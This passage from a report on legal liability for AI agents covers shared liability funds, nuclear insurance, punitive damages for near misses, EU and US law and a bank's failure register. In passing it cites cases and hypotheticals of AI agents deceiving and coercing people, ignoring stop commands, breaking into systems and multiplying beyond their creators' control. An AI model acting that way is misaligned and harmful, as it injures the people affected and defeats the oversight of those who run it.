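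Nagaraj and Lee state that their parameters are illustrative, and so are the numbers here. The floor follows from the assumption that the shock hits the whole fleet. No one yet knows how often agents that share a model fail together or how much those failures cost. Some common shocks can still be insured. Insurers already cover hurricanes, which damage many houses at once, by spreading the losses across other insurers and unrelated risks. That becomes difficult when the shock is large compared with the money available worldwide.

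### Making all frontier firms share the excess

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a company building the most capable AI models causes a catastrophe and can't pay all the damages, the other companies building such models should have to cover the rest, with riskier firms paying larger shares. The proposal is modeled on state guaranty funds, through which insurers cover the obligations of a failed insurer.

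This example treats the $100 million firm as a member, although real frontier firms are much richer. After its $10 billion accident, it pays everything it has, and three other firms divide the remaining $9.9 billion. If the formula assigns them 50%, 30% and 20%, they pay $4.95 billion, $2.97 billion and $1.98 billion. The victims receive full compensation as long as all three can pay.

The effect on deterrence is less direct. The first firm still can't lose more than $100 million, so the $50,000 precaution is still worth only $5,000 to it. But halving the risk is worth $495,000 to the other three firms together, so they have good reason to demand the precaution or even buy it themselves. Friedman expects firms to monitor each other, share safety technology and agree on audits, and suggests an explicit antitrust exemption to allow this.

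Friedman also considers whether sharing the cost would make firms careless. The simplest safeguard is to make the responsible firm spend all its own money before the others pay. He allows for exceptions, since bankrupting a firm close to a safety breakthrough could make everyone less safe.

The formula for the shares is a weak point. Friedman suggests basing them on computing power, model size and AI revenue. These are easy to measure, but they track a firm's scale better than its caution. A firm that took a good precaution without shrinking its business might owe the same share as before.

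Friedman describes the scheme as no panacea. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion and notes that AI could help someone release something worse. A catastrophe of that kind might also destroy much of the value of the other AI firms just as they had to pay victims. The scheme also depends on courts finding the first firm liable.

### The layers of the Price-Anderson Act

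The US nuclear industry already works under a shared scheme. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 and has extended it to the end of 2065. Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives these limits for one accident at a large reactor:

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance for the site | Private insurers | $500 million |
| Charge on the industry after the accident | Owners of all 95 covered reactors | Up to $158.0 million per reactor, about $15.0 billion in total |
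| Surcharge | The same owners | Up to 5% more, bringing the overall total to about $16.3 billion |
| Anything above that | Congress decides | No fixed amount or source of money |

The scheme has paid small claims well. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* reports that after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, cover was available by the time the governor recommended that pregnant women and families with young children leave. Insurers advanced evacuated families money for living expenses. The accident eventually cost the insurance pools about $71 million, and no accident has needed the second layer. After a severe release of radiation, reactor owners must also give up most of their legal defences, which makes it easier for victims to claim.

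A large accident would be harder to cover. Each reactor's owner pays at most $24.7 million a year into the second layer, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan involved three reactors and caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The limit for a similar accident in the United States would be $47.8 billion.

Critics call the limit on the nuclear industry's liability an unjustified subsidy because the industry doesn't bear the full cost of the worst accidents. Supporters reply that victims get a secure source of money that ordinary lawsuits might not provide. Both can be right, since the same scheme can improve compensation and weaken deterrence. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (*Catastrophic Liability*, 2025) see the nuclear industry as a useful precedent for AI, but point out that a limit on liability doesn't limit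 the harm.

Copying the Price-Anderson scheme for AI would be difficult. Regulators license and count reactors, and an accident at one plant usually leaves the owners of the others able to pay. There are far fewer frontier AI firms than reactors, and a single event could hurt several of them financially. Ordinary US insurance policies exclude nuclear accidents because Price-Anderson covers them, but no comparable scheme covers the losses that insurers have begun to exclude for AI.

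### Charging for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, law professor Gabriel Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which compensation wouldn't be feasible. He therefore proposes that when a smaller harm is connected to the risk of a catastrophe, courts should make firms pay for that risk through punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's own loss.

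Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them, and some become ill. The system has shown that it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues its task in ways its developers didn't intend, and a more capable system with the same fault might have done far more damage. The patients would receive compensation for their illness plus a share of the damages for that larger risk. The formula for one claimant's share is

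*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ/*C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ/*E*ₐ)

*N* is the expected harm that nobody could practically compensate. *C*ₚ is the claimant's own loss, and *C*ₜ is the total expected loss from harms that courts can compensate. The last fraction compares how closely the claimant's injury is connected to the larger risk (*E*ₚ) with the average for all such injuries (*E*ₐ). The connection is strong if precautions against the injury also reduce the larger risk.

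For the $100 million firm, *N* is about $1 million. Suppose its agent's smaller harms have an expected total of $200,000, and one customer loses $50,000 because the agent ignores a command to stop. If that fault is as closely connected to the possible $10 billion loss as the average smaller harm, the customer receives $50,000 in compensation and $250,000 in punitive damages. Across all the smaller harms, the firm can expect to pay about $1 million in punitive damages for the larger risk. Halving that risk would therefore save it about $500,000, so it buys the $50,000 precaution. The firm can afford these awards, although it could not afford damages for the catastrophe.

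Much depends on estimating *N*. Weil suggests testing how likely an AI system is to be capable of causing each kind of catastrophe, and how likely it would be to do so if it could. Adding up the expected harms gives a minimum, because the tests may miss some dangers. The estimate should reflect what a reasonable developer could have known when it trained or deployed the system.

The awards can also be too large to pay. Weil's example assumes a 1-in-a-million chance of human extinction. If a court valued 8 billion lives at $10 million each, the punitive damages would be $80 billion, and all but the richest companies would be judgment-proof again. Insurance may not help, since PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reports that the ISO changes for 2026 also include a new exclusion for punitive damages.

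Weil (2024) acknowledges in *The limits of liability* that his proposal can't address risks that come without warning, such as those from an agent that produces no near misses. The formula could even reward a firm for removing the warnings. Reducing small harms doesn't lower the total punitive damages unless the larger risk also falls, but a firm that prevented all small harms would pay nothing, even if the larger risk remained. Weil now combines near-miss damages with strict liability and with insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to a talk announcement from Harvard College (2026). Compulsory insurance would put a price on some of the risk even if no near miss occurred.

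### Harms that money cannot repair

These remedies all provide money or a reason to avoid owing it, but some harms would remain even if the responsible party had unlimited funds. If a hospital's agent orders a fatal dose of a drug, the hospital can support the patient's family but can't compensate the patient. If an agent publishes someone's medical history, damages may cover a lost job but can't make the information secret again. A bank could meet the recovery condition of its check by setting aside enough to pay any award in such cases, but the money wouldn't undo the harm.

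Deterrence can still work in both examples. A hospital that expects to pay heavily for a death has a reason to prevent it, even though the payment can't bring the patient back. The main danger is that courts will set the amount too low, especially for a secret, because its value to the person who kept it is hard to measure.

If a small group used AI to take over a government and keep power indefinitely, it could also control the courts, leaving victims nowhere to bring a claim. Liability is weak even before such a takeover. Weil notes that AI-generated misinformation or interference in elections is unlikely to lead to a liability claim, and that the law often shields governments from liability. Officials also respond more to political incentives than to the prospect of damages.

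In the most extreme catastrophe, there would be no court and nobody left to bring a claim. Compensation would be impossible, and the threat of damages couldn't deter anyone, because everyone would know that nobody could collect them.

Liability can still deter such a catastrophe if the law charges firms for the risk instead of the harm. A firm would pay near-miss damages or an insurance premium while courts still exist and people can still change the system, so the charge could influence its decisions even if nobody would survive the catastrophe. This is a good reply to the claim that liability is useless against extinction, but it addresses only deterrence. It also requires a reasonable estimate of the risk and an occasion to charge for it. For near-miss damages, that occasion is a smaller accident, which a group planning to seize power might not cause.

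A charge also allows a firm to go ahead if it is willing to pay. That is acceptable for many risks, but people may not want to let a company buy the right to run even a small risk of extinction. Direct safety rules can forbid the activity or require particular precautions, whatever the firm is worth. Shavell points out that the effectiveness of these rules depends on the regulator's ability to design them, and that a firm that follows them doesn't pay for the risk that remains.

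## Reaching and proving a case against the responsible party

Money set aside for victims doesn't help them if they can't bring a claim. Suppose the bank's agent sends a homebuyer's 60 units to the wrong account and the purchase falls through. The seller, who has never dealt with the bank, was about to buy another house and loses a 15-unit deposit on it. To recover anything through the courts, the buyer and the seller each have to learn what happened, identify who ran the system, find a court with power over that company, prove the claim and collect the money.

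The buyer may be able to get a refund without proving a case against the responsible party, because payment law in the EU and the US requires banks to refund many transfers that the customer didn't authorise. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a US law firm, says these rules only partly fit AI agents. If a customer asks an agent to book a good hotel and it books a far more expensive one than expected, the customer did authorise a booking. The firm notes that S. 5051, a Senate bill on AI agents, doesn't settle who bears the loss when an agent acts without authorisation. The seller can't ask the buyer's bank for a refund because it has no account there.

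### Learning of the harm and naming a defendant

The buyer knows by noon that the money hasn't arrived, but other victims may never find out that an AI system harmed them. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes MyCity, a New York City chatbot that told business owners they could legally take a cut of their workers' tips. A waiter whose employer followed this advice would earn less and have no reason to suspect a chatbot.

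Sometimes only the company running an AI agent can notice the agent's mistake. When a Claude model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, according to Fortune. The White House's Super Intelligence Force then told AI companies to report incidents and fix any harm, as Stanciuc (2026) recounts in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. A bank can promise in advance to notify everyone affected by a mistake, but it can keep that promise only for the mistakes it detects.

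The victim then has to identify the responsible party. The buyer knows which bank holds the account, but an agent that visits other people's websites may leave no sign of who sent it. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a House bill under which NIST, the US standards agency, would write standards to help companies identify the agents on their networks and who is behind them. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a federal registry of trusted agents, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. Both proposals would make honest operators easier to find, but someone who runs an agent to commit fraud is unlikely to register it.

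Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center tells Farrar that one agent may distribute a task across thousands of subagents, and that no human can then easily reconstruct the chain of decisions. The records in Kurz and colleagues' contract would identify the agent and employee behind each payment that passed through the bank's check, but they wouldn't show what happened inside another company's subagent unless that company also kept records and agreed to share them.

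### Finding a court with power over the company

A court generally can't decide a claim against a company that has no connection to the place where the court sits. To deal with this, the bank can agree in advance that victims may sue it in their home courts, name someone there to accept legal papers, and require the same of its suppliers. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would make part of this compulsory. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, a foreign developer would have to name an agent to receive legal papers before deploying an AI system in the United States, and the Attorney General would publish a register of these agents.

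Even if a company accepts the court's authority, its money may be in another country, and the victim may have to ask a court there to enforce the judgment.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), gives victims someone nearer to sue when the manufacturer is based outside the Union. It makes the importer and any authorised representative liable alongside the manufacturer. If there is neither, the company that handled storage and dispatch is liable. A victim who can't identify any of these can ask the distributor to name one of them or its own supplier, and the distributor becomes liable if it doesn't do so within a month. These rules work well for physical products, but when a European customer downloads an agent directly from a foreign developer's website, there may be no European company in the supply chain.

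### Losses that the EU directive leaves out

If the bank started using its agent in November 2026, before the revised directive applied, the 1985 directive still governs the agent. Under the revised directive, a company that develops a product for its own use counts as a manufacturer, so a bank that builds its own agent is a manufacturer even if it never sells the agent.

But the European Union's lawmakers limited who can claim and for what. Only natural persons have a right to compensation, and only for death or injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. The limits have large effects on the irreversible acts that AI agents commit:

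| Harm from a defective agent | Can a private person claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| It sends 60 units to the wrong account | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| It deletes a rental company's bookings | No, because the company uses the data for business |
| It deletes a family's photographs | Yes |
| It publishes someone's medical history | Not for the disclosure itself, but yes if it causes medically recognised psychological harm |
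| It orders a harmful dose of a drug | Yes, for the injury and the financial losses that follow from it |

So the directive entitles neither the buyer nor the seller to compensation, however defective the agent was. Lawmakers had reasons for choosing this gap. When the buyer's payment fails, the seller can't buy the next house, its owner can't buy another, and so on along a chain of ten households. If all of them could sue a software company for one error, the company couldn't predict what it might owe and insurers would struggle to set a price. Physical injury affects fewer people. The directive also excludes business property, in keeping with its stated aim of protecting consumers and other natural persons. Businesses can insure their own property and negotiate with their suppliers, although a small car rental firm has little power to negotiate with a cloud provider.

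The directive leaves other national rules and data protection law in place. The buyer can therefore sue the bank for breach of contract, and the seller can try to prove fault under national law, if that law allows claims for purely financial loss. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help with claims based on fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under some conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so people with claims outside product liability still depend on each country's rules of evidence.

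The product directive also needs national legislation, which member states must have in force by 9 December 2026. They can't make the directive's protection stronger or weaker except where it allows them to. Private parties generally can't enforce a directive directly against each other, so in a country that misses the deadline, a victim would have to rely on existing national law and ask the court to interpret it in line with the directive as far as possible.

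### Getting the evidence

Suppose an agent deletes a family's photographs, a loss the directive covers. The family has to prove that the agent was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. In deciding this, a court must consider the product's ability to keep learning and, if the product's purpose is to prevent damage, any failure to prevent it. Such failures could matter to companies that sell pre-commit checks.

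The developer has nearly all the evidence. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for strict liability for the most powerful AI systems, argues that proving negligence or a defect is an impossible burden when the design and training choices are locked inside a few companies. The European Union's directive reduces the burden in several ways:

- If the family presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court must order the developer to disclose the relevant evidence it has, within limits that protect trade secrets.
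- If the developer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the agent was defective. It presumes the same if the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- Once the family has established a defect, the court presumes causation if the damage is typical of that defect.
- If the technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the family need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

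The developer can rebut each presumption. The disclosure rule is also weak because a company has to hand over only evidence at its disposal, so one that never kept logs has none to withhold. The family could then try the rule on excessive difficulty, but a company that records little may still be in a better position than one that records everything. Regulators therefore have a good reason to require records instead of leaving them to the discretion of likely defendants. A US House bill would require companies to preserve forensic records of certain incidents, including the model's weights, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

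A bank can also save the exact version of the agent, its instructions and the information it received. An independent expert could then run the same request many times to see how often the mistake recurs.

### Whether unpredictability defeats causation

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that AI largely resembles ordinary products and that tort law needs targeted adjustments. Many legal scholars argue instead that AI breaks the existing rules because nobody can predict or fully explain what it does, an attitude Herbosch calls "technological exceptionalism". He opposes proposals such as legal personhood for AI systems and strict liability for AI as an abnormally dangerous activity. On causation, he compares AI with medical malpractice, where courts have long decided cases in which it may be uncertain whether better treatment would have cured the patient.

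The comparison works because predicting an outcome is different from determining what caused it. A doctor may be unable to predict which patients will recover, but an expert can still estimate how much a mistake reduced their chances. Civil courts usually ask whether the defendant's mistake more likely than not caused the harm.

Suppose the bank's agent normally misdirects 5 payments in 10,000, and after a careless update it misdirects 8. If the update only added errors, it caused 3 of every 8. With no other evidence about the buyer's payment, the probability that the update caused the error is 37.5%, so the buyer loses. If the rate had risen to 12 in 10,000, the probability would be 7 in 12, or about 58%, and the buyer would win. In general, if *r*₀ is the error rate before the mistake and *r*₁ the rate afterwards, the probability is

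(*r*₁ − *r*₀) / *r*₁

which exceeds one half only when the rate has more than doubled. Nobody needs to know why the agent made any particular error.

The rule is harsh in the first case, where the careless update caused more than a third of the errors but no individual customer can prove that it caused theirs. Some US courts relax the rule in medical cases by compensating patients for a lost chance of recovery. By analogy, each customer with a misdirected payment of 60 units could receive 37.5% of it, or 22.5 units.

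It can be easier to sue over a missing safeguard than over the model. Suppose a reasonable bank would have run a check that stops nine in ten misdirected payments, and this bank ran none. There is then a 90% probability that the omission caused the buyer's loss. The agent's unpredictability even helps the claim, because it makes the need for a check more obvious.

Herbosch therefore seems right that unpredictability doesn't defeat causation in principle. He accepts that complexity and opacity create real difficulties, which affect the evidence. Without logs or access to the old version of the agent, the buyer can't estimate either error rate. Negligence also requires foreseeable harm, but courts usually ask whether the defendant could foresee that kind of harm, not the exact way it happened. A bank, for example, can foresee that its payment agent will sometimes pay the wrong person.

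One of his proposed adjustments, treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, would help victims in the United States. US manufacturers are liable for manufacturing defects however careful they were. A claim about defective design, by contrast, often requires the victim to show that a reasonable and safer design existed, and few victims could design a safer AI model.

### Defences and time limits

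A developer can also escape liability under the European Union's directive by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time. This development-risk defence exists because companies can't guard against undiscoverable dangers, and liability for them might keep useful products off the market. The argument against it is that the victim couldn't have discovered the danger either, while the company earned money from the product. The directive lets member states keep existing rules that remove the defence, if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. They can also introduce new rules that remove it for specific categories of product, if doing so is in the public interest.

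The defence may be less useful for AI agents than it looks. The test is what science could have discovered, regardless of what the developer knew, and researchers have published a great deal about agents that invent facts or obey planted instructions. The test also applies for as long as the developer controls the product, for example through updates, so a developer that can still update an agent in 2029 can't rely only on what people knew at its launch in 2027. A separate defence, that the defect appeared only after the sale, isn't available if the defect came from an update under the developer's control or from a missing safety update.

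A developer cannot reduce what it owes by showing that a third party, such as a criminal who tricked the agent, contributed to the damage. A court may, however, reduce the compensation if the victim was also at fault.

Time limits can bar a claim even when nobody disputes it. Under the directive, a victim has three years to sue from the day they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the identity of a liable company. The right also expires ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if a personal injury was slow to appear. Suppose a developer releases an agent in January 2027. It corrupts a family's photographs in 2036, and they notice in March 2037. The three years have just begun, but the ten years ended in January, so the family receives no compensation.

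Lawmakers set final deadlines because evidence disappears, witnesses forget and companies need to know when they can stop holding money for old products. These reasons are weaker when the evidence is digital records, which a company can keep cheaply. An agent also changes more than a household appliance does, and an update that counts as a substantial modification starts a new ten-year period. To count, an update must meet the tests in safety law. Where there are none, it must change the product in ways the original risk assessment didn't foresee and also increase or alter the danger. A routine update probably doesn't qualify. No law prevents the bank from keeping its records for longer than ten years and promising to pay valid claims that arrive late.

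### American law and "rogue" agents

The United States has no general federal statute on AI liability, so most claims depend on state law about negligence and defective products. Courts have begun to apply product law to AI. In a case about the chatbot company Character.AI, a court let a product liability claim proceed, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. The court did not decide who was liable, and Bexis (2025) noted that no court had yet found liability in the chatbot cases. US courts also commonly reject product and negligence claims for purely financial loss, which would be a serious obstacle for the seller.

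Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* counts about 100 AI measures enacted in 38 states during 2025. One of the most relevant, California's Assembly Bill 316, took effect in January 2026 and stops a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, so the victim still has to prove the rest of the case. Congress may override some state measures. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports on a House draft, and Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a Senate draft that would replace state AI laws and give companies a federal duty of care.

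The Trump administration holds that existing liability law works better than new rules. On 25 September 2026, Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, gave the administration's clearest message yet on autonomous agents, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*. Ferguson objected to describing agents as if they were people because he thinks it lets companies avoid responsibility. He argued that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He also said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan concludes that companies will need tamper-proof logs of who authorised each task, what permissions they gave and which limits they enforced.

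The tool comparison is convincing for an agent that carries out its instructions. It is less helpful for a "rogue" agent that does something nobody told it to do, because the question is then what the company should have done to prevent it. Ferguson's remarks also don't give victims a claim of their own. The FTC enforces its founding statute, and private individuals can't sue under it, although an FTC investigation may uncover evidence that victims can use. The agency has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI evaluator METR.

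The gap is widest in the law on hacking. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires a person to access a computer intentionally. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that this makes the act poorly suited to autonomous agents, Zweifel-Keegan reports. If an agent breaks into a computer on its own initiative, no person may have had the required intent. Gabriel Weil, whose punitive damages proposal appeared earlier, told Bloomberg that agents could do things that would be crimes for a human and "no one could be liable under current law", Stanciuc reports. His warning applies only to some acts by agents. For example, a bank that carelessly let its agent misdirect a payment would still face an ordinary claim from its customer.

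Several bills would narrow the gap. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy propose making operators and developers criminally and civilly liable when agents hack (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities, so nobody would have to prove that they intended a break-in. Hawley's support for new rules puts him at odds with the White House and much of his party (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, and would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). Under the AI LEAD Act, a company sued over an AI system it used could ask the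 court to be dismissed from the case if the developer was available and solvent (National Law Review, *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, 2025). Victims of a misconfigured payment agent might then have to sue a distant developer instead of the bank they know.

None of these proposals was law at the start of December 2026. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2 December 2026) still finds essential gaps in liability, especially for the developers of AI models.

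### Contracts and people who never signed them

Suppose the supplier's contract with the bank limits the supplier's liability to 10 units, and a court allows the seller to recover the lost deposit of 15 from either company. The contract can't reduce the seller's claim, because the seller never agreed to it. The limit still applies between the two companies, so if the bank pays the 15 units, it can recover at most 10 from the supplier and bears the other 5 itself.

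The same limit applies to clauses that choose a court or require private arbitration. The bank may be able to enforce such a clause against its customers, but generally not against the seller. The European Union's directive goes further and bars companies from limiting their liability under it by contract, even towards victims who signed.

These clauses still affect who ultimately pays. The Future of Life Institute complains that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that can't test or fix the underlying model. This may not matter to a victim if the smaller company can pay, but it gives the developer less reason to make the model safer. The directive also lets contracts shift some losses away from small companies. A manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product can agree not to seek reimbursement from that company for a defect, and the victim's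 claim stays the same because the manufacturer is liable too.

A contract can benefit outsiders more easily than it can bind them. The bank could promise, in its terms or in a public undertaking, to compensate anyone who loses money through its agent's errors, and state that that person may enforce the promise. The seller would then have a claim for a purely financial loss that tort law may not recognise. Few banks would make this promise without a cap, and a seller whose losses exceed the cap could still sue for the rest where the law allows it.

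### Agents with nobody behind them

All of this assumes that there is a company to sue. Weinstock and his Harvard colleagues Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can answer for them, borrowing from medieval English law on animals. As Farrar describes the four groups, low-risk systems with owners are like Pomeranians, and high-risk ones are like pit bulls, which need closer regulation. Low-risk systems without a clear owner are like foxes, which medieval communities tolerated, and high-risk ones are like wolves, which those communities set out to kill.

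Copied open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, can fall into either ownerless group. Suppose a researcher publishes a model, a stranger removes its safeguards and republishes it, and an unknown person uses that version to empty the buyer's account. That person is liable but may be impossible to find. The researcher may have taken reasonable care, and the stranger, who perhaps didn't, may also be anonymous. Farrar notes that a creator who intentionally shared a malicious model, or was extremely careless, could still be liable.

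The European Union's directive excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. The exclusion is meant to protect volunteers, who earn nothing from their work and could hardly insure against everything others might do with it. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable for the whole product. But when someone misuses software that came straight from a volunteer, the victim has no one to sue under the directive.

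An agent might also have no owner. Farrar imagines a network of agents that earn money, write software and create further agents after their creators have lost control. The article cites the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform, as one version of this. But everyone soon knew whose agents they were, so the incident is better evidence that a company can lose control of its agents than that victims will be unable to find the company. If an agent has no owner, a contract or log helps the victim only if it leads to a person or to money that a court can seize. Some of the protection would have to come from banks and websites refusing to deal with agents that nobody vouches for.

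In the last of these cases, the victim knows who was responsible, but the company has dissolved. The ten-year limit in the European Union's directive continues to run, and a judgment against a company that no longer exists is worth nothing. An insurance policy or trust fund can still compensate the victim if it allows direct claims, as can a parent company's guarantee. Otherwise the victim can look for another liable company, such as an importer or the maker of a defective component. The directive allows but doesn't require member states to compensate victims through special schemes when every liable company is insolvent, has ceased to exist or can't be held liable. Victims in countries without such a scheme bear the loss themselves. Under the directive, these schemes should preferably not use public money.

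## Planning for the failures that remain

Courts work slowly, and many victims of an AI agent's mistake will never get to court. The bank can help much sooner if it decides in advance which failures it is willing to risk and what it will do when one occurs. To make both decisions, it first needs a list of the failures its pre-commit check can't stop.

### The register

For each failure, the bank writes down how likely it is, how much harm it could do, what signs would reveal it, and its owner, the employee who watches for it and has the power to act on it. The entries below are illustrative and assume that the bank's agent makes 10,000 large payments a year.

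| Failure | Likelihood | Size | Warning sign | Owner | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal's evidence passes every test and one payment goes astray | 1 in 100,000 payments | $200,000 | The payee's account number changed recently | Head of payments | Delay, then accept what remains |
| A faulty update misdirects 500 payments | 1 in 1,000 each year | $100 million | Two confirmed errors on one day | Head of technology | Narrow |
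| The agent sends a customer's medical records to outsiders | Unknown | No sum repairs it | A request to send customer data outside the bank | Head of data protection | Forbid |
| The bank holds a genuine payment and the customer loses a house | Unknown | A deposit and the house | The payment has a completion deadline | Head of customer service | Narrow the hold |

The bank can enter "unknown," which is much safer than entering zero. It can replace this with a number after counting its wrongful holds for a year.

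The last column contains one of four choices: forbid, narrow, delay or accept. The bank should forbid an act if money can't repair the harm and the agent doesn't need to do it. If a customer needs medical records sent somewhere, an employee can send them. Narrowing an act still allows it but limits the harm a mistake can do, and delaying it gives someone time to find the mistake. The bank should accept only the risk that remains, and only if it can pay the victim soon enough for the money to help.

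The faulty update shows how much narrowing can achieve. The agent makes about 40 payments per working day, so a fault would take more than 12 working days to misdirect 500. Suppose the agent's authority lapses every evening, and an employee renews it only after confirming with the intended recipients that the day's money arrived. The fault could then misdirect at most 40 payments, and the largest possible loss would fall from $100 million to $8 million.

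### Why a reserve sized to the average fails

If 1 payment in 100,000 goes wrong, the bank can expect 0.1 single errors a year, at an expected cost of $20,000 a year. The faulty update, a common shock, has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $100 million loss, which adds $100,000. The total expected cost is $120,000 a year, or $12 per payment.

That figure is useful for setting fees but not for sizing a reserve, because no year's loss is close to the average. In about 90% of years the bank loses nothing. In most of the others it makes one error, which costs $200,000, more than a reserve of that size would hold. After the common shock, the reserve would cover about 0.1% of the loss.

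A reserve of $400,000 would cover two single errors, and the bank would make three or more in a year only about once in 6,500 years. No realistic reserve could cover the shock, so the bank has to shrink it first and then find insurance or a guarantee for the $8 million that remains. Confirming payments daily would lower the shock's expected cost from $100,000 a year to $8,000, so it is worth up to $92,000 a year based on expected losses alone. If a $100 million loss would ruin the bank, it should be willing to spend more.

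How the bank lists its losses can hide this problem. If it listed 500 scenarios with one misdirected payment in each, a $200,000 fund would be enough for each scenario taken separately. Kurz and colleagues prevent this by requiring losses that can arise together to be listed in the same scenario. They also require the money to be available within the period in which each instrument can pay out, and cite banking guidance that calls for testing stresses both separately and in combination.

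### The value of waiting

Arrow and Fisher's 1974 argument about irreversible decisions helps in deciding when to delay. Suppose a payment brings a gain of 10, with a 5% chance that it also causes an irreversible loss of 100. Sending it now is worth 10 − 0.05 × 100, or 5 on average, so a bank that had to decide immediately would send it.

Now suppose the bank can wait a day, at a cost of 2, and learn whether the payment is dangerous. The bank would send the payment in the 95% of cases where it is safe and cancel it otherwise. Waiting is worth 0.95 × 10 − 2, or 7.5.

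Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the original model, in which someone must decide whether to develop a piece of land or preserve it. He compares a planner who replaces the uncertain future with its average and one who waits, learns and then chooses. Before the cost of waiting, the difference between them is

E[max] − max[E]

The first term is the average result of making the best choice after learning the facts, which is 9.5 in the payment example. The second is the average result of the choice that looks best beforehand, which is 5. The difference, here 4.5, can never be negative, because someone who learns a fact can ignore it. It also doesn't depend on disliking risk. Fisher shows that Dixit and Pindyck's option theory of investment leads to the same formula.

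If the gain is *G*, the loss *L*, the chance of the loss *p* and the cost of waiting *C*, and the payment is worth sending on average, then waiting is better when

*p*(*L* − *G*) > *C*

With the numbers above, the left side is 0.05 × 90, or 4.5, and the right side is 2. At the same cost, waiting would be worthwhile for any danger above about 2.2%.

The argument fails if the bank learns nothing while it waits. Holding a payment overnight doesn't make it safer unless somebody calls the supplier. If the call exposes only some of the dangerous payments, the benefit of waiting shrinks in proportion, and the bank should not wait if the call exposes fewer than about 44% of them. The bank can also learn some things only by acting. For example, it has to switch its agent on to find out how it handles live payments, although it can start with small ones.

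Delay can also do irreversible harm. OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of climate policy, where governments may be unable to recover money spent on controlling emissions, but may also be unable to reverse the damage that builds up while they wait for better science. In the payment example, suppose a day's delay brings a 5% chance that the customer will lose a house, which is also a loss of 100. Waiting is then worth 7.5 − 5, or 2.5, while sending the payment immediately is worth 5, so the bank should send it immediately. The two choices are equally good when the chance is 2.5%.

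Little evidence exists on how much waiting is worth in practice. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which the value of waiting mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. A bank with poor estimates of its losses would probably gain more from improving those estimates than from refining its theory of when to wait.

### The day a payment goes wrong

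Suppose the bank pays a criminal's invoice at eleven in the morning, and at noon the customer, who is buying a house, reports that the seller has received nothing. The bank doesn't yet know whether its agent, its approver or the customer made the mistake. If it waits to find out before acting, the purchase will probably fail.

The plan therefore names someone who must answer for the payment whether or not anyone was at fault. In this case the head of payments takes charge and authorises an interim payment the same afternoon. A payment at two o'clock may save a purchase that a larger sum next year could not. The bank risks paying a customer who was part of the fraud, so it can make the money repayable if the investigation finds that the customer was involved.

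Someone also has to preserve the evidence, including the agent's exact version and the approver's workload that morning, before routine deletion or a software update destroys it. Kurz and colleagues add that the bank may need two timestamps for each event, one for when it took effect and one for when the system recorded it. In a test, they recovered five specified facts from each of 47 complete records. That is encouraging for banks with complete records, but they didn't test whether records survive in storage.

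The bank should then tell everyone affected, including the seller, who isn't its customer. A useful notice includes a description of what happened, the name of the organisation responsible and instructions for disputing that description. It also includes a reference number for the payment, so the seller can ask about it without knowing anything about the bank's software.

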